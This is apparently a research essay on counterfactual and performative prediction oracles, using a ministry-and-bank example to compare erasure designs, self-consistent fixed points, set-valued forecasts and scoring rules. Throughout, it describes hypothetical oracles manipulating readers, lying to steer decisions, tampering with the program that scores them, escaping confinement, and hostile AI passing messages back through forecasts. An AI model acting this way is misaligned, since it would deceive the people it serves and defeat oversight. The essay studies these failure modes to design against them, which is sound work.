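The choice of scoring rule can matter as well. Suppose the ministry asks which of two banks is more likely to fail, and how likely that is. Bank A has a 20% chance and bank B a 10% chance. Under the squared penalty, an accurate forecast p has an expected score of −p(1 − p), which is −0.16 for A and −0.09 for B. The oracle would name B, because B's fate is easier to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this with a rule whose expected score rises with the probability. One such rule is

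S = o² + 2o(F − o)

An accurate forecast then earns p² on average, or 0.04 for A and 0.01 for B, so the oracle names A.

*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) reports that the best suggestions for this design used the oracle to automate or speed up difficult human work, by asking what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. The ministry could ask for the report its analysts would write about a bank after a month of study. The analysts would have to do that work only if the answer was erased.

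This method works poorly for questions about the distant future. Under the contest's rules, the oracle answers only one question per episode and gets its score by the end of that episode. If the ministry asked whether a bank would fail within ten years and the device hid the answer, the score would arrive ten years later. The oracle would also be describing a decade in which the ministry couldn't consult it again.

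Longer forecasts also leave more time for something dangerous to happen before the outcome is known. Suppose the ministry asks what advice its staff would send back to themselves after a month without the forecast. If a hostile AI system had taken control by then, an accurate oracle would predict that system's message instead of the staff's, and today's staff would read it.

When forecasts overlap, such a message can travel back further. An oracle in March predicts what people will write in April, and by then they may have read another oracle's prediction of what people will write in May. Armstrong awarded $150 to the participant who found this "bucket chain". The participants' partial solution was for nobody to use an oracle for N days after an N-day forecast is erased. The March oracle would then be predicting an April with no second prediction to copy. A hostile system that arose within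 the first month could still get its message through.

### What the oracle has learned

Suppose an oracle has learned to predict the effect of its own published forecast, so it puts a bank's chance of failing at 95%. If the device erases that answer, the bank's chance of failing is only 20%, and training pushes the oracle away from such answers. Historical data contain no such corrections, so Rubi and Johannes think training on them could produce a different system from training with erasures.

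But good scores in unread weeks don't show what the oracle is trying to do. Dai at first argued that the oracle couldn't cheat if a secure program compared the hidden answer with the outcome. The researcher Alex Turner objected that the program is a physical system, which the oracle might be able to influence. Dai then distinguished an oracle that tries to make its answer match the outcome from one that tries to make the program record a small error. The two behave identically in training until the second gets a chance to tamper with the program.

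The first kind isn't entirely safe either. If it escaped its confinement, it could make its forecast come true by interfering with the bank. Dai concluded that the designers need an oracle that reduces its error while acting as if it had no influence on the outcome, even when it does, and called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

An oracle might also care about its scores in later weeks. It gets no score in a week when its answer is read, but it could use that answer to make future questions easier, perhaps by frightening the ministry into nationalising every bank. Whether training would produce such an oracle depends partly on the method. A commenter on Dai's post imagined a method that scrambles the network after each failure and leaves it unchanged after each success. Over a long period, this would favour a network that arranges easy questions for itself. The commenter later agreed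 that the argument doesn't seem to apply to gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the network to reduce its error on the current question. Another commenter thought that long-term aims could still emerge if they were simpler to learn than an interest in one question at a time.

Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that doesn't know it has readers, since such an oracle would have no reason to influence them. They expect this to be hard to achieve, because an oracle could infer its own existence from as little as the fact that machines can make predictions. Training with erasures is easier, but the resulting oracle still knows it can have readers. It may describe a week in which nobody reads its forecast while knowing that the ministry has a 99% chance of reading it.

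## Predict the world in which the answer is read

Heitzig wants the oracle to forecast the week in which the ministry reads its answer. Anyone who asks a question and reads the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads the answer" is false, and could have predicted that before asking. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, a forecast based on that premise describes a different world from the one they live in.

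The objection applies however the answer goes unread. The forecast for the bank differs depending on whether a flipped bit, a phone call or a random deletion keeps the ministry from reading the answer, but none of these forecasts is for a week in which the ministry has just read "20%". The objection doesn't apply when reactions to the answer don't matter. A question about last year's tax receipts, for example, has the same correct answer whether or not anyone reads the AI's response.

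Heitzig worries about an oracle that can choose which way to influence people. He doesn't regard the influence itself as a fault, since people consult an oracle to learn something and act on it.

### A forecast that stays true after publication

A forecast that stays true after publication is a fixed point, like 15% and 95% in the bank example. Heitzig calls it self-consistent. If B is the event in question, A everything already known and p the reported probability, the condition is

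P(B | A, answer = p) = p

Like Bengio and colleagues, Heitzig treats the answer as an intervention.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can account for the effect of publishing the forecast. Let R(p) be the bank's chance of failing after the oracle publishes p. Since R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1, the graph of R starts on or above the diagonal line R(p) = p and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the line at some p, where the published forecast equals the bank's actual chance of failing.

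Real reactions may well have jumps. For example, a ministry that lends to every bank with a forecast above 50% would create a jump at 50%. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some later authors thought the 1954 result rarely applies because of such jumps.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example with no fixed point. The true chance is one percentage point above any forecast of 50% or lower, and one point below any forecast higher than 50%. But an oracle that tosses a coin to choose between 50% and a figure just above it is right on average. Perdomo proves that an oracle can always find randomised forecasts of this kind efficiently, however people react.

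Such forecasts can still be poor. In that example they have an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst result possible, while always forecasting 0% gives an error of 0.01. The oracle can get the lower error only by changing the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting the world as it is. Both are ways to score well in performative prediction, the branch of machine learning that studies predictions affecting their own outcomes.

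### Several forecasts that would all come true

The 1954 argument guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be more. The newspaper example from Oesterheld and colleagues has three, at 10%, 60% and 90%, with expected squared penalties of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The scoring rule therefore doesn't favor the forecast at which the bank is probably safe over the one at which a run is probable.

An oracle free to report any probability would score better still by announcing 100%. Under that example's formula, this announcement produces a run 94.6% of the time, for a penalty of only 0.054. Every other announcement has a higher penalty, so the best-scoring oracle tells readers that a run is certain.

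Restricting the oracle to fixed points would rule out that answer but leave three others. Heitzig argues that a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule the oracle uses to choose among them, perhaps in favour of worlds that are easier to predict.

His own example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and how hard everyone works and how much money arrives depend on it. If the oracle announces a single probability p, the company's chance of success becomes

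g(p) = p − (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(25p/12 + 25/36)

The fixed points are 10%, 80% and 90%. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance is 40%, which is the baseline.

Suppose the founder tries to find a self-consistent forecast by starting from the baseline of 40% and repeatedly asking what would happen if the oracle announced the latest figure. Announcing 40% would lead to 31%, announcing 31% would lead to 23%, and the figures would then fall to 17%, 14% and eventually 10%. The fixed point at 80% is unstable, so a forecast that starts just below it also falls to 10%, and one that starts just above it rises to 90%.

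### A range in place of a number

Heitzig removes the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. He first considers requiring only that the set contain the chance of success once the set is public. This is too weak, because the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both pass, which leaves the oracle with the same choice as before. The range from 0% to 100% also passes, but it gives no information about the chance of success.

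His stronger condition allows for readers who narrow the answer down. An investor who hears "10% to 40%" may settle on 10% and act on that. Let f(C) be the chance of success when people act on the set C. The oracle's answer must satisfy

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }

So the result stays within the answer however readers narrow it, and some way of narrowing the answer would produce each figure in it.

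Many sets can satisfy this condition, but there is always a smallest one, contained in all the others, and Heitzig's oracle reports it. The condition uses a rule that maps each set to the collection of reactions to all its subsets. Enlarging a set gives it more subsets, which can add reactions but never remove any. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a rule with this property always has a smallest solution, called its least fixed point.

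To calculate it for the start-up, we need to know how people react to a set. Heitzig supposes that they respond to the midpoint m of its range, but that ambiguity unsettles them and pulls the result towards the baseline. If w is the width of the range, then

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

The calculation starts from the empty set, which stands for giving no answer:

| Set so far | Reactions to all its subsets |
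|---|---|
| Empty | 40% |
| 40% | 40%, 31% |
| 40%, 31% | 40%, 31%, 27%, 23% |

Continuing in this way fills in every value from 10% to about 26%, plus isolated points up to 40%. The result never reaches 80% or 90% because the baseline is below the 80% tipping point. It is also awkward to tell a founder this.

Heitzig offers two ways to tidy it up. The even-handed version starts from the baseline together with every self-consistent number, so that it favours none of them. For the start-up, this gives the whole interval from 10% to 90%. The other version allows only intervals as answers, and Heitzig proves a simple result about it under three conditions:

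- The reaction g has no jumps.
- A higher forecast never leads to a lower outcome.
- Announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the single figures in it.

The answer is then the range between the baseline and the equilibrium that someone would reach by starting at the baseline and asking repeatedly. With a baseline of 40%, that range would be 10% to 40%.

The start-up breaks the third condition. Announcing 95% leads to a 93.3% chance of success and announcing 100% leads to 95%, but announcing "95% to 100%" leads to 92.7%, because the range is ambiguous. This happens to do no harm here, because any range between 10% and 40% produces a reaction between 10% and 40%, so the interval version still gives that answer.

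The even-handed answer avoids favouring an equilibrium, but it gives the founder little information. If the oracle tells everyone "10% to 90%", the chance of success is about 41%. The oracle can calculate this, but it can't announce 41% instead of the range, because doing so would lower the chance to 32%.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies a related method, which predicts a set of possible outcomes that must contain the true one with a chosen probability. When people react too strongly to the predictions, no procedure can guarantee this while keeping the sets small enough to be useful.

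### The baseline is a world without the answer

Every answer that meets Heitzig's condition includes the reaction to the empty set, because the empty set is a subset of every set. He describes this reaction as what happens if the oracle refuses to answer. The calculation therefore starts from a world without the oracle's information, the kind of world he had rejected as the subject of the forecast.

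The choice of unread world can decide the whole result. Suppose the bank has fixed points at 15% and 95% and a tipping point at 25%, and meets the three conditions. If the oracle gives no answer and nobody misses it, the chance of failure is 20%, and the interval is 15% to 20%. If the missing answer puzzles the analyst and starts rumours, the chance is 30%, and the interval is 30% to 95%. When the oracle simply forecast one of these unread worlds, the choice between them changed its answer by 10 percentage points. Now the choice determines whether the oracle reports a fairly safe bank or one that could be close to collapse.

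Heitzig's definition narrows the choice. People notice a refusal, so the puzzled analyst is closer to what he describes than the analyst who was given other work. But programmers would still have to specify who learns of the refusal and what those people take it to mean.

The calculation also requires the reaction to every answer that the oracle considers but doesn't give. Only the published answer has an observed outcome, so the oracle must estimate the others as counterfactuals. Heitzig lists how to do this as an open problem.

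### Other ways to settle the choice

In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the scaffold chooses among fixed points by criteria that people wrote in advance. If no fixed point exists, it can pick the forecast with the smallest error. According to Heitzig, the suggested criteria include measures of calibration and a preference for the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm.

For the bank, that preference would select 15% over 95%. Heitzig offers his construction as a way to select without discretion, though he acknowledges that the scaffold releases one output while his oracle reports a set. This neutrality seems a doubtful advantage, since hardly anyone wants an oracle to be neutral between a bank run and no bank run, and publishing "15% to 95%" might start a run. An openly stated preference for less harm is easier to defend if the people who write it agree on what counts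 as harm. In the start-up's case they might not, since a confident forecast helps the founder but could cost her investors money.

Designers could also change the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a question with two outcomes, if the forecast's effect on the result has a known limit, some proper scoring rule brings the best-scoring report as close to self-consistent as the designers like. But such a rule makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. An oracle trained this way might predict well when probabilities are near two-thirds and badly when they are near one-half.

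Such a rule also still always favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so in the newspaper example it would select 90% or 10%. Designers could presumably set it up to favour the lowest chance of a run, but then they would be choosing the outcome themselves. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Errors can be sizeable under ordinary rules too. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

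Training can also lead to a fixed point without rewarding the oracle for its choice. After each forecast, the training method moves the oracle towards the observed outcome, as if the forecast had not affected it. If reactions are mild enough, the forecasts settle at a fixed point. In the newspaper example, an oracle that started at 50% would drift down to 10%, and one that started at 70% would drift up to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues think that this is probably safer than maximising the score, because the oracle isn't selecting a fixed point for any purpose. But whether the newspaper reports a safe bank or a doomed one then depends on the oracle's arbitrary starting forecast.

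*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) has several predictors compete. They forecast what would happen under each action the reader could take, rather than what will happen after publication, which removes the reader's reaction as a source of influence. Without competition, this creates a new opportunity to manipulate the reader. Suppose a loan would give the bank a 50% chance of survival and a merger would give it 25%. A single predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happens. If it is honest, the ministry makes the loan, and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims the loan has only a 20% chance of working, the ministry picks the merger. The outcome is then easier to predict, because the bank will probably fail, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

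Hudson's remedy is to subtract the rival's score from each predictor's own. Predictors no longer gain by steering the ministry towards a predictable outcome, because that raises both scores equally. Lying about the loan is also risky, because if the ministry acts on the most favourable forecast it receives for each option, the rival can truthfully report 50%, get the loan chosen and win. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the ministry picks the best option and gets honest forecasts for it, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

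In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, predictors trained without competition learned to influence the choice, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. The results kept improving when the predictors competed. The proof assumes that all the predictors have the same information, and Hudson leaves relaxing that assumption to future work.

Competition between predictors solves a different problem from Heitzig's. If two competing predictors both announce 15%, or both announce 95%, each scores zero. Competition gives them no reason to prefer a bank run, but it doesn't help the ministry choose which of the two forecasts to publish.

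### Warnings that ought to turn out wrong

Those who prefer unread worlds can reply with Koen Holtman's point that people want some warnings to turn out wrong.

A self-consistent forecast can hide the danger. Suppose a bank has an 80% chance of failing without a loan and a 5% chance with one. The ministry never lends on a forecast of 5% or less and always lends on one of 15% or more. In between, its chance of lending rises steadily. For a forecast p between 5% and 15%, the bank's chance of failing is

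R(p) = 80% − 7.5 × (p − 5%)

The only fixed point is about 13.8%. If the oracle publishes that, the ministry lends 88% of the time, and the forecast is accurate. If it publishes 80%, its forecast for the world in which the answer goes unread, the ministry always lends, and the bank's chance of failing drops to 5%. The second forecast is inaccurate but much better for the bank. The ministry also learns from it how likely the bank is to fail without the loan, while a ministry that reads "13.8%" can't tell a sound bank from one that depends on being rescued.

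Reporting a set helps only a little. Heitzig's theorem doesn't apply, because here a higher forecast leads to a lower chance of failure. If we again allow only intervals, and reporting a range doesn't itself provoke a reaction, the answer is 5% to 80%. That range includes both figures the ministry needs but doesn't connect either one to the loan.

A defender of self-consistency could answer that the ministry should instead ask how likely the bank is to fail if the ministry doesn't lend, so that the forecast assumes no loan. That works if only the ministry reads the reply. If depositors read it too, a self-consistent answer has to include the run it causes, and might be 95%. The ministry then couldn't tell how much of that risk comes from the bank's weakness and how much from the warning.

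The right world to predict therefore depends on the decision the forecast has to inform. Officials deciding whether to lend need to know what happens if they do nothing and nobody hears a warning. A depositor who has just seen the forecast on the news needs to know what happens now that everyone else has seen it.

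## What people and other predictors would do without the answer

To forecast a week in which nobody reads its answer, the ministry's oracle has to predict what people would do instead. The bank's chance of failing was 20% if the staff carried on with their work, 30% if a blank screen puzzled the analyst, and 50% if the ministry hired a forecasting firm whose worries leaked.

### A system that cares about one near-impossible case

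Armstrong has another proposal for making a system behave as if its answer would go unread, and people's reactions are its weak point. The answer travels to the analyst along a wire that runs through a noisy gas. It almost always arrives intact, but there is a minute chance that the gas molecules will move in a way that replaces it with random characters. Armstrong calls this a thermodynamic miracle, though unlike Lewis's miracles, it breaks no law of nature.

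Let X be the event in which the gas scrambles the answer, and let u be the answer's score if X happens. If X doesn't happen, the oracle gets a constant score C whatever it wrote. Its expected score is

P(not X) × C + P(X) × u

As in the erasure design, the oracle must be unable to affect the probability, here P(X). The first term is then the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one with the highest u. The oracle assigns X a probability near zero, but it answers as if X were certain.

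For example, suppose P(X) is one in a million, C is 0.5, and the score is again 1 minus the squared error. In unread weeks, a forecast of 20% scores 0.84 on average and a forecast of 95% scores 0.28. Their overall expected scores are then 0.50000034 and 0.49999978, so the honest forecast of 20% scores higher, by a margin that doesn't depend on C.

A system that learns by trial and error would never detect a margin of less than a millionth of a point. The method therefore suits only systems whose goals programmers can write down directly. Its advantage is that the ministry almost never loses an answer, whereas the erasure design has to hide some answers to score them.

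Armstrong calls the miracle "false" because the first AI can act as if it happened when it did not. Suppose people send a 100-digit binary code down the wire to switch on a second AI. The first AI cares only about cases in which the gas replaces the code with random digits, which would match the code about once in 10³⁰ tries. It therefore plans as if the second AI will stay off. If the code then arrives unchanged, the only remaining case the first AI cares about is one in which the gas replaced the code with an identical copy. It starts planning for a world in which the second AI is on, although people know that the signal simply got through.

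Armstrong recommended sending every oracle's output through a process like this by default. Some designs can't do this because they score the answer by how its first reader reacts. For those, he suggested isolating the reader and having the oracle act as if a nuclear bomb would go off before the reader could talk to anyone. That could work for a question about the reader's opinion, but a bomb would almost certainly change the bank's week.

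### How people would explain the missing answer

Armstrong saw two problems with near-impossible events. People who witnessed one might decide that their whole picture of the world was wrong and behave wildly. Or they might be embarrassed by the failure and try again.

The first reaction can be reasonable. Suppose that someone sabotages the wire in one week in 10,000, and the gas scrambles the answer in one week in a million. Over ten million weeks, that makes 1,000 cases of sabotage and 10 cases of scrambling by the gas. Staff who found a garbled answer without knowing the cause would be right to think sabotage 99% likely, and they might ask who wanted to hide the forecast for this particular bank. If their suspicions got out and raised the bank's chance of failing to 40%, the oracle would have to forecast 40%, even though it takes as given that the gas was to blame.

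*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a stranger version of this problem, in which people in the predicted world see something that would be very unlikely in reality but certain in a simulation. They then have strong evidence that they are in a simulation, and may act quite differently from people in the actual world.

Armstrong's remedy is to add a much more common way for the answer to get lost. The message first passes through a stage that blocks it 1% of the time, and then through the gas, which blocks it with a tiny probability ε. Both faults look the same to the analyst. The oracle can tell them apart, and it still cares only about the second. If people know the odds, then on seeing a missing answer they should conclude

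P(common block | answer missing) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99ε) ≈ 1 − 100ε

If ε is one in a million, then out of 100 million messages, the first stage blocks 1 million and the gas blocks 99 of the remaining 99 million. The chance that a missing message is a common block is therefore 1,000,000/1,000,099, or about 99.99%.

The common block also makes sabotage a much less likely explanation for a missing answer. Ten million weeks would contain about 100,000 common blocks, so sabotage would account for only about 1% of missing answers. The staff would be used to losing an answer now and then, and would have no reason to doubt their understanding of the world.

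Whether a fluke that everyone mistakes for a routine fault has the same effect as an actual fault depends on the question. For most forecasts about a bank it does, because depositors and analysts respond to what they believe happened, so the forecast goes back to 20%.

But the event itself is as improbable as before, and this matters wherever its true cause could come out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineer examines the equipment during the week, finds that the common block never operated, and sets off the sabotage rumours after all. The forecast becomes

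0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22%

If asked whether the gas had ever scrambled a message, an oracle would also have to answer "yes", which is false in the actual world. The physicist who asked about exceptions to law L had the same problem.

The remedy also gives up the main advantage of a near-impossible event, because the ministry loses one answer in 100. The ministry could then have the oracle forecast the weeks with a common block, which are ordinary weeks that really happen. That is close to the erasure design, so the gas seems to add little for an oracle that only makes predictions. The gas may be more useful for a system that acts, if its designers don't want the case its objective covers to come up one time in 100.

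### Asking again

Blocking answers more often addresses the worry that people will behave wildly when it happens, but they may still ask again. Armstrong argues that a 1% risk is large enough for people to plan for, whereas nobody plans for a one-in-a-million fault. People can agree in advance not to pursue the question, or arrange some insurance against losing the answer.

Without such plans, the first oracle may base its forecast partly on a second oracle's answer, as Armstrong and O'Rourke warn. Let E₁ be the erasure of the first oracle's answer and E₂ the erasure of the second's. The ministry wants the expected outcome given both E₁ and E₂, but the first oracle's reward depends on E₁ alone.

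Asking a second oracle causes trouble when its answer changes the outcome, but sometimes it does no harm. Suppose a bank will survive unless an oracle announces that it will fail. The second oracle, forecasting a week with no answers at all, predicts that the bank will survive. People read this prediction and the bank survives. The first oracle can foresee this, so it makes the same prediction.

The size of the effect depends on how often people ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke's fictional companies, which earn 70% of their usual profit plus 60% of the predicted figure when people read a forecast, give convenient numbers for an illustration. Let a company be on course for a profit of 10. If people read a forecast p, it earns

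0.7 × 10 + 0.6 × p = 7 + 0.6p

Now suppose that after an erasure people put the question to the same oracle again in a share r of cases, and read its reply o. Training pushes the oracle towards the average outcome after an erasure, so it settles where

o = (1 − r) × 10 + r × (7 + 0.6o)

| How often people ask again after an erasure | Forecast the oracle settles on |
|---|---|
| Never | 10 |
| One time in ten | 10.3 |
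| Half the time | 12.1 |
| Always | 17.5 |

It hardly matters here if people occasionally ask again after an erasure. But if they always do, the oracle reaches 17.5, the same fixed point it would reach if it learned from published forecasts, so the erasures have no effect.

A rule against repeating questions is hard to keep. Rubi and Johannes expect that operators will want all their questions answered, and so may rephrase a lost question or split it into parts. More generally, the answers to different questions can be logically connected, so one answer can reveal information about a hidden one. If the device erased the forecast for the bank, the ministry might innocently ask how much the deposit insurance fund will pay out this week. If the bank is the only one in trouble, the reply reveals most of the forecast.

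### Two oracles that each ignore only their own answer

Even if the ministry never asks again, someone else may have an oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have one and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own forecast, but accounts for people seeing the other firm's.

The company on course for a profit of 10 shows where this leads. (The numbers are again only an illustration, not an experimental result.) The first oracle starts with 10. The second expects people to read that 10, so it predicts 7 + 0.6 × 10 = 13. The first expects people to read 13 and revises its forecast to 14.8. The next revisions are 15.9, 16.5 and 16.9, and the two oracles settle where each forecast is the right response to the other:

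o₁ = 7 + 0.6 × o₂

o₂ = 7 + 0.6 × o₁

The only solution is for both forecasts to be 17.5. If people treat two matching forecasts as they would treat one, the company then earns 17.5, instead of the 10 it would have earned if nobody had read either forecast.

Neither oracle is trying to influence anyone, but together they have found a fixed point. The problem wouldn't show up in the scores, because when a device hides the first oracle's answer, people still read 17.5 from the second, the company earns 17.5, and the first oracle gets a perfect score.

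If there is only one fixed point, the damage is an inflated profit. The bank has a tipping point at 25%, so two such oracles would settle at 15% if they started from 20%, but at 95% if they started from 30%.

The forecasts might also fail to settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that affect their own outcomes, gives the standard condition under which a single system settles when it repeatedly retrains on the results of its last forecast. If the system is scored by squared error, as it is here, it is sure to reach a single stable point when a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than one point. In the company's case, the outcome moves by 0.6 points, so the gap between the forecast and 17.5 shrinks to 60% of its previous size at each step.

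A third firm could break that condition. If people react separately to every forecast they read, each oracle accounts for two others and predicts 7 + 1.2 × o. Forecasts that start at 10 rise to 19, 29.8 and 42.8, and keep growing. Another review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), reports that the dynamics can become unstable when several financial institutions predict the same market.

Most of this research is mathematical. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, few researchers have run real-world experiments, and most take an existing dataset and add an invented reaction to the predictions. Researchers also mostly look for ways to reach a stable point, but the ministry needs something else, because 17.5 is stable and still the wrong forecast for a week when nobody reads it.

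One remedy is for the firms to share a random draw. A reader commenting on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* pointed out that separate oracles will learn from one another unless their owners use the same random numbers in the same way. If two devices each hid 1% of answers independently, both answers would be hidden in one week in 10,000, or about once in 190 years. A shared draw would hide both in one week in 100. But every firm whose forecasts affect the bank would have to join, including competitors who gain by publishing when the others don't.

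### Oracles that assume they don't exist

Rubi and Johannes argue that having each oracle assume it doesn't exist only limits the number of steps in the chain of forecasts. With n such oracles, each one forecasts a world with n − 1 of them, in which each forecasts a world with n − 2, and so on.

For the company, a single oracle of this kind predicts 10. Each of two oracles imagines a world in which only the other exists and publishes 10, so each predicts 13. With three oracles the figure is 14.8, and with ten it is 17.4. In general,

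forecast = 17.5 − 7.5 × 0.6ⁿ⁻¹

A few oracles therefore give a forecast that describes neither the unread world nor the actual one. If two oracles both publish 13 and people treat them as one forecast, the company earns 14.8.

The chain can form even with only one oracle. If the oracle assumes that it doesn't exist, it should expect people to build a replacement, which would reason the same way about its own absence. Rubi and Johannes expect the answers to pass back down the chain until they reach a fixed point.

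It also doesn't help much if an oracle merely fails to recognise itself. It may know that the ministry consults a forecasting system without realising that it is the system. It would then try to predict what the system will announce and how people will react, which could again lead it to a fixed point. Rubi and Johannes think this might be safer than an oracle that deliberately picks the fixed point with the best score, but nobody would know in advance which fixed point it would reach.

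### Which predictors to remove

All these problems arise because the hypothetical world still contains something that can take the missing answer's place. There are four main proposals for removing it or making it harmless:

| What the oracle assumes | Whom people can still consult | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can ever read an oracle's answer | Human forecasters and simpler software | No such week ever occurs, so it can't supply training data |
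| No oracle can exist | Human forecasters and simpler software | Someone has to decide which programs count as oracles |
| A simple predictor replaces every oracle | The simple predictor | Someone has to choose what it announces |
| No powerful AI exists | People and weaker AI | The actual world relies heavily on AI |

Rubi and Johannes think that only a world in which oracles do not and cannot exist would prevent fixed points from arising between oracles. They know of no way to train for it. A random device can hide one answer, but it can't produce a week in which oracles are impossible. A world in which oracles exist but nobody can read their answers has the same drawback, although it differs less from the actual world.

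It is also unclear which predictors to remove from the hypothetical world. Many ordinary programs make predictions, and Rubi and Johannes mention stock-market flash crashes as a case where such programs may have made their own predictions come true. People can do the same without machines, as in asset bubbles, and Senator Schumer would still have written his letter about IndyMac in a world without oracles.

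The forecast loses more of its usefulness on some questions than on others. Rubi and Johannes suggest that people in a world without AI might still do useful research on making AI safe. But they would not produce good policies for delaying AGI (AI that could match people at most intellectual work), because they would have nothing to delay.

### A simple predictor as a stand-in

Rubi and Johannes suggest that the oracle forecast a world in which a much simpler predictor, with a fixed set of probabilities, has replaced it. People in that world already have an answer, so they have less reason to look for another. The chain also stops after one step, because the simple predictor doesn't reason about anyone.

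If the stand-in announces s, the forecast for the company is 7 + 0.6s, so announcing 10 gives a forecast of 13 and announcing 0 gives 7. For the bank, the earlier table of announcements gives a forecast of 15% if the stand-in announces 15%, and 95% if it announces 95%. Whoever chooses the stand-in therefore has a lot of control over the forecast, and Rubi and Johannes warn that leaving that choice to the oracle would be risky.

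The ministry could choose openly and in advance, for example by using the average failure rate of similar banks over the past ten years. That figure wouldn't depend on anything the oracle writes, so the oracle would gain nothing by steering. With several firms, each oracle would have to assume that a stand-in had replaced all the oracles, since otherwise it would go back to predicting its rivals.

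The stand-in works best if people find it worth consulting but not alarming. If people in the hypothetical week trust it, its number affects the bank. But if they know that the number never changes, they will probably ignore it and look for a better forecaster, which reopens the gap.

### Removing powerful AI altogether

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, a paper about language models that predict what would follow from given observations, finds fault with milder proposals and ends up with the most drastic one. If designers describe a world in which people ignore a powerful predictor, that may be so odd that the model infers a sinister explanation, such as a deceptive AI that has already taken over. The situation is less odd if people commit beforehand to ignoring the output after a certain random draw. But other predictors may still try to predict what the output would have been, and people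 may read those predictions.

Similar training makes this worse because if two models tend to give similar answers, each can treat its own answer as a sign of what the other will say. A model could then favour a forecast that would come true if both made it, even in a world where the model itself was absent. The paper therefore concludes that designers probably need to describe a world with no powerful AI.

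They can do this only through observations, such as news reports, because they can't tell the model directly what is true. The paper suggests reports of events that would hold back AI development, including a disaster at the chip factories, a severe solar flare, or a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive.

But the reports must not be too improbable. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to a powerful AI already existing in secret and faking whatever reports the designers describe. If the disaster has a probability of only one in 10,000, the reports are ten times as likely to be fake as real. The model would then predict a world run by a powerful AI, even though the designers had asked for a world without one. The ministry's staff suspected sabotage by the same reasoning.

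Another option in the paper is to ask only about the past, which a prediction can't affect. Users could ask the model about the months between the end of its training data and its own construction, or about an earlier period in which history went differently. This could suit research questions, since people in an imagined past could work for decades without AI. It doesn't suit a ministry that needs a forecast for Friday. According to the paper, a model that has evidence that it exists may also steer every imagined history towards its own creation, so those histories would again include the predictor.

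### How far the actual world has moved

*Conditioning Predictive Models* appeared in January 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old. By that month ChatGPT had passed 100 million users, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Become Fastest App To Reach 1 Billion Monthly Active Users* (2026). Most people could have imagined a world without powerful AI just by remembering the previous summer.

That world is now much further from the actual one. Meltwater's *Digital 2027 Report* (2026) estimates that 3.24 billion people, or 38.9% of the world's population, use generative AI tools each month. That number grew by about 1.2 billion, or 57.2%, in a year. If one user in 1,000 asked an AI in a given week whether their bank was safe, that would be more than 3 million people.

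These figures count all users, including people who ask only for recipes and so have no effect on a bank. They also include tools far weaker than the predictors that *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses. But people seem to rely on the tools more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which uses the company's own data on individual plans, finds that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks the longer they have it.

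Many users could also ask another AI assistant. ChatGPT had 47% of downloads among six major AI apps in the second quarter of 2026, down from 67% a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower reported by NDTV Profit. Americans who downloaded the rival app Claude in early 2026 used ChatGPT only about 5% less the following month, so most of them apparently kept both. If one assistant didn't answer a question about a bank, they could ask the other within seconds.

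This supports Rubi and Johannes's point that a collection of oracles hardly changes when one member is missing. An oracle that hides only its own answer may soon forecast nearly the same week as one that hides nothing. Removing powerful AI altogether avoids that, but the forecast of 20% or 30% would then apply to a different economy, in which businesses, newspapers and perhaps the bank itself have lost tools they use every day.

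A narrow stand-in looks like a better compromise for the ministry. The oracle could assume that every AI system works as usual, except that they all answer questions about this bank with the ten-year average failure rate. The forecast would leave out other systems' assessments of the bank while keeping the rest of the economy as it is. But people who got the same figure from every assistant might wonder why, and the oracle would have to predict that too.

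## When the assumption contradicts what the system already knows

An oracle that is supposed to assume its answer goes unread may have strong evidence that people will read it. If the ministry has published every forecast for years, the oracle's data are full of news stories that quote them. To reason about an unread week, the oracle has to ignore some of this evidence or explain it.

### The jury and the street brawl

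Stuart Armstrong's essay *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* sets out the options using the trial of a man called RM for the murder of Tybalt C. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that RM took part in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge interrupts to say that RM's conviction for the brawl is spent, meaning old enough for the law to disregard, and tells the jurors to act as if he had not been in it.

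In Armstrong's model, there is a 99.9% chance that someone who took part in the brawl is of bad character and, given the other evidence, a 99.9% chance that a man of bad character is guilty. Armstrong is equally confident that the journalist and the judge would have said what they did if the brawl happened, and would not have if it didn't. The jurors therefore have to imagine that there was no brawl while remembering an exchange that makes little sense without one. Armstrong describes four ways to do this.

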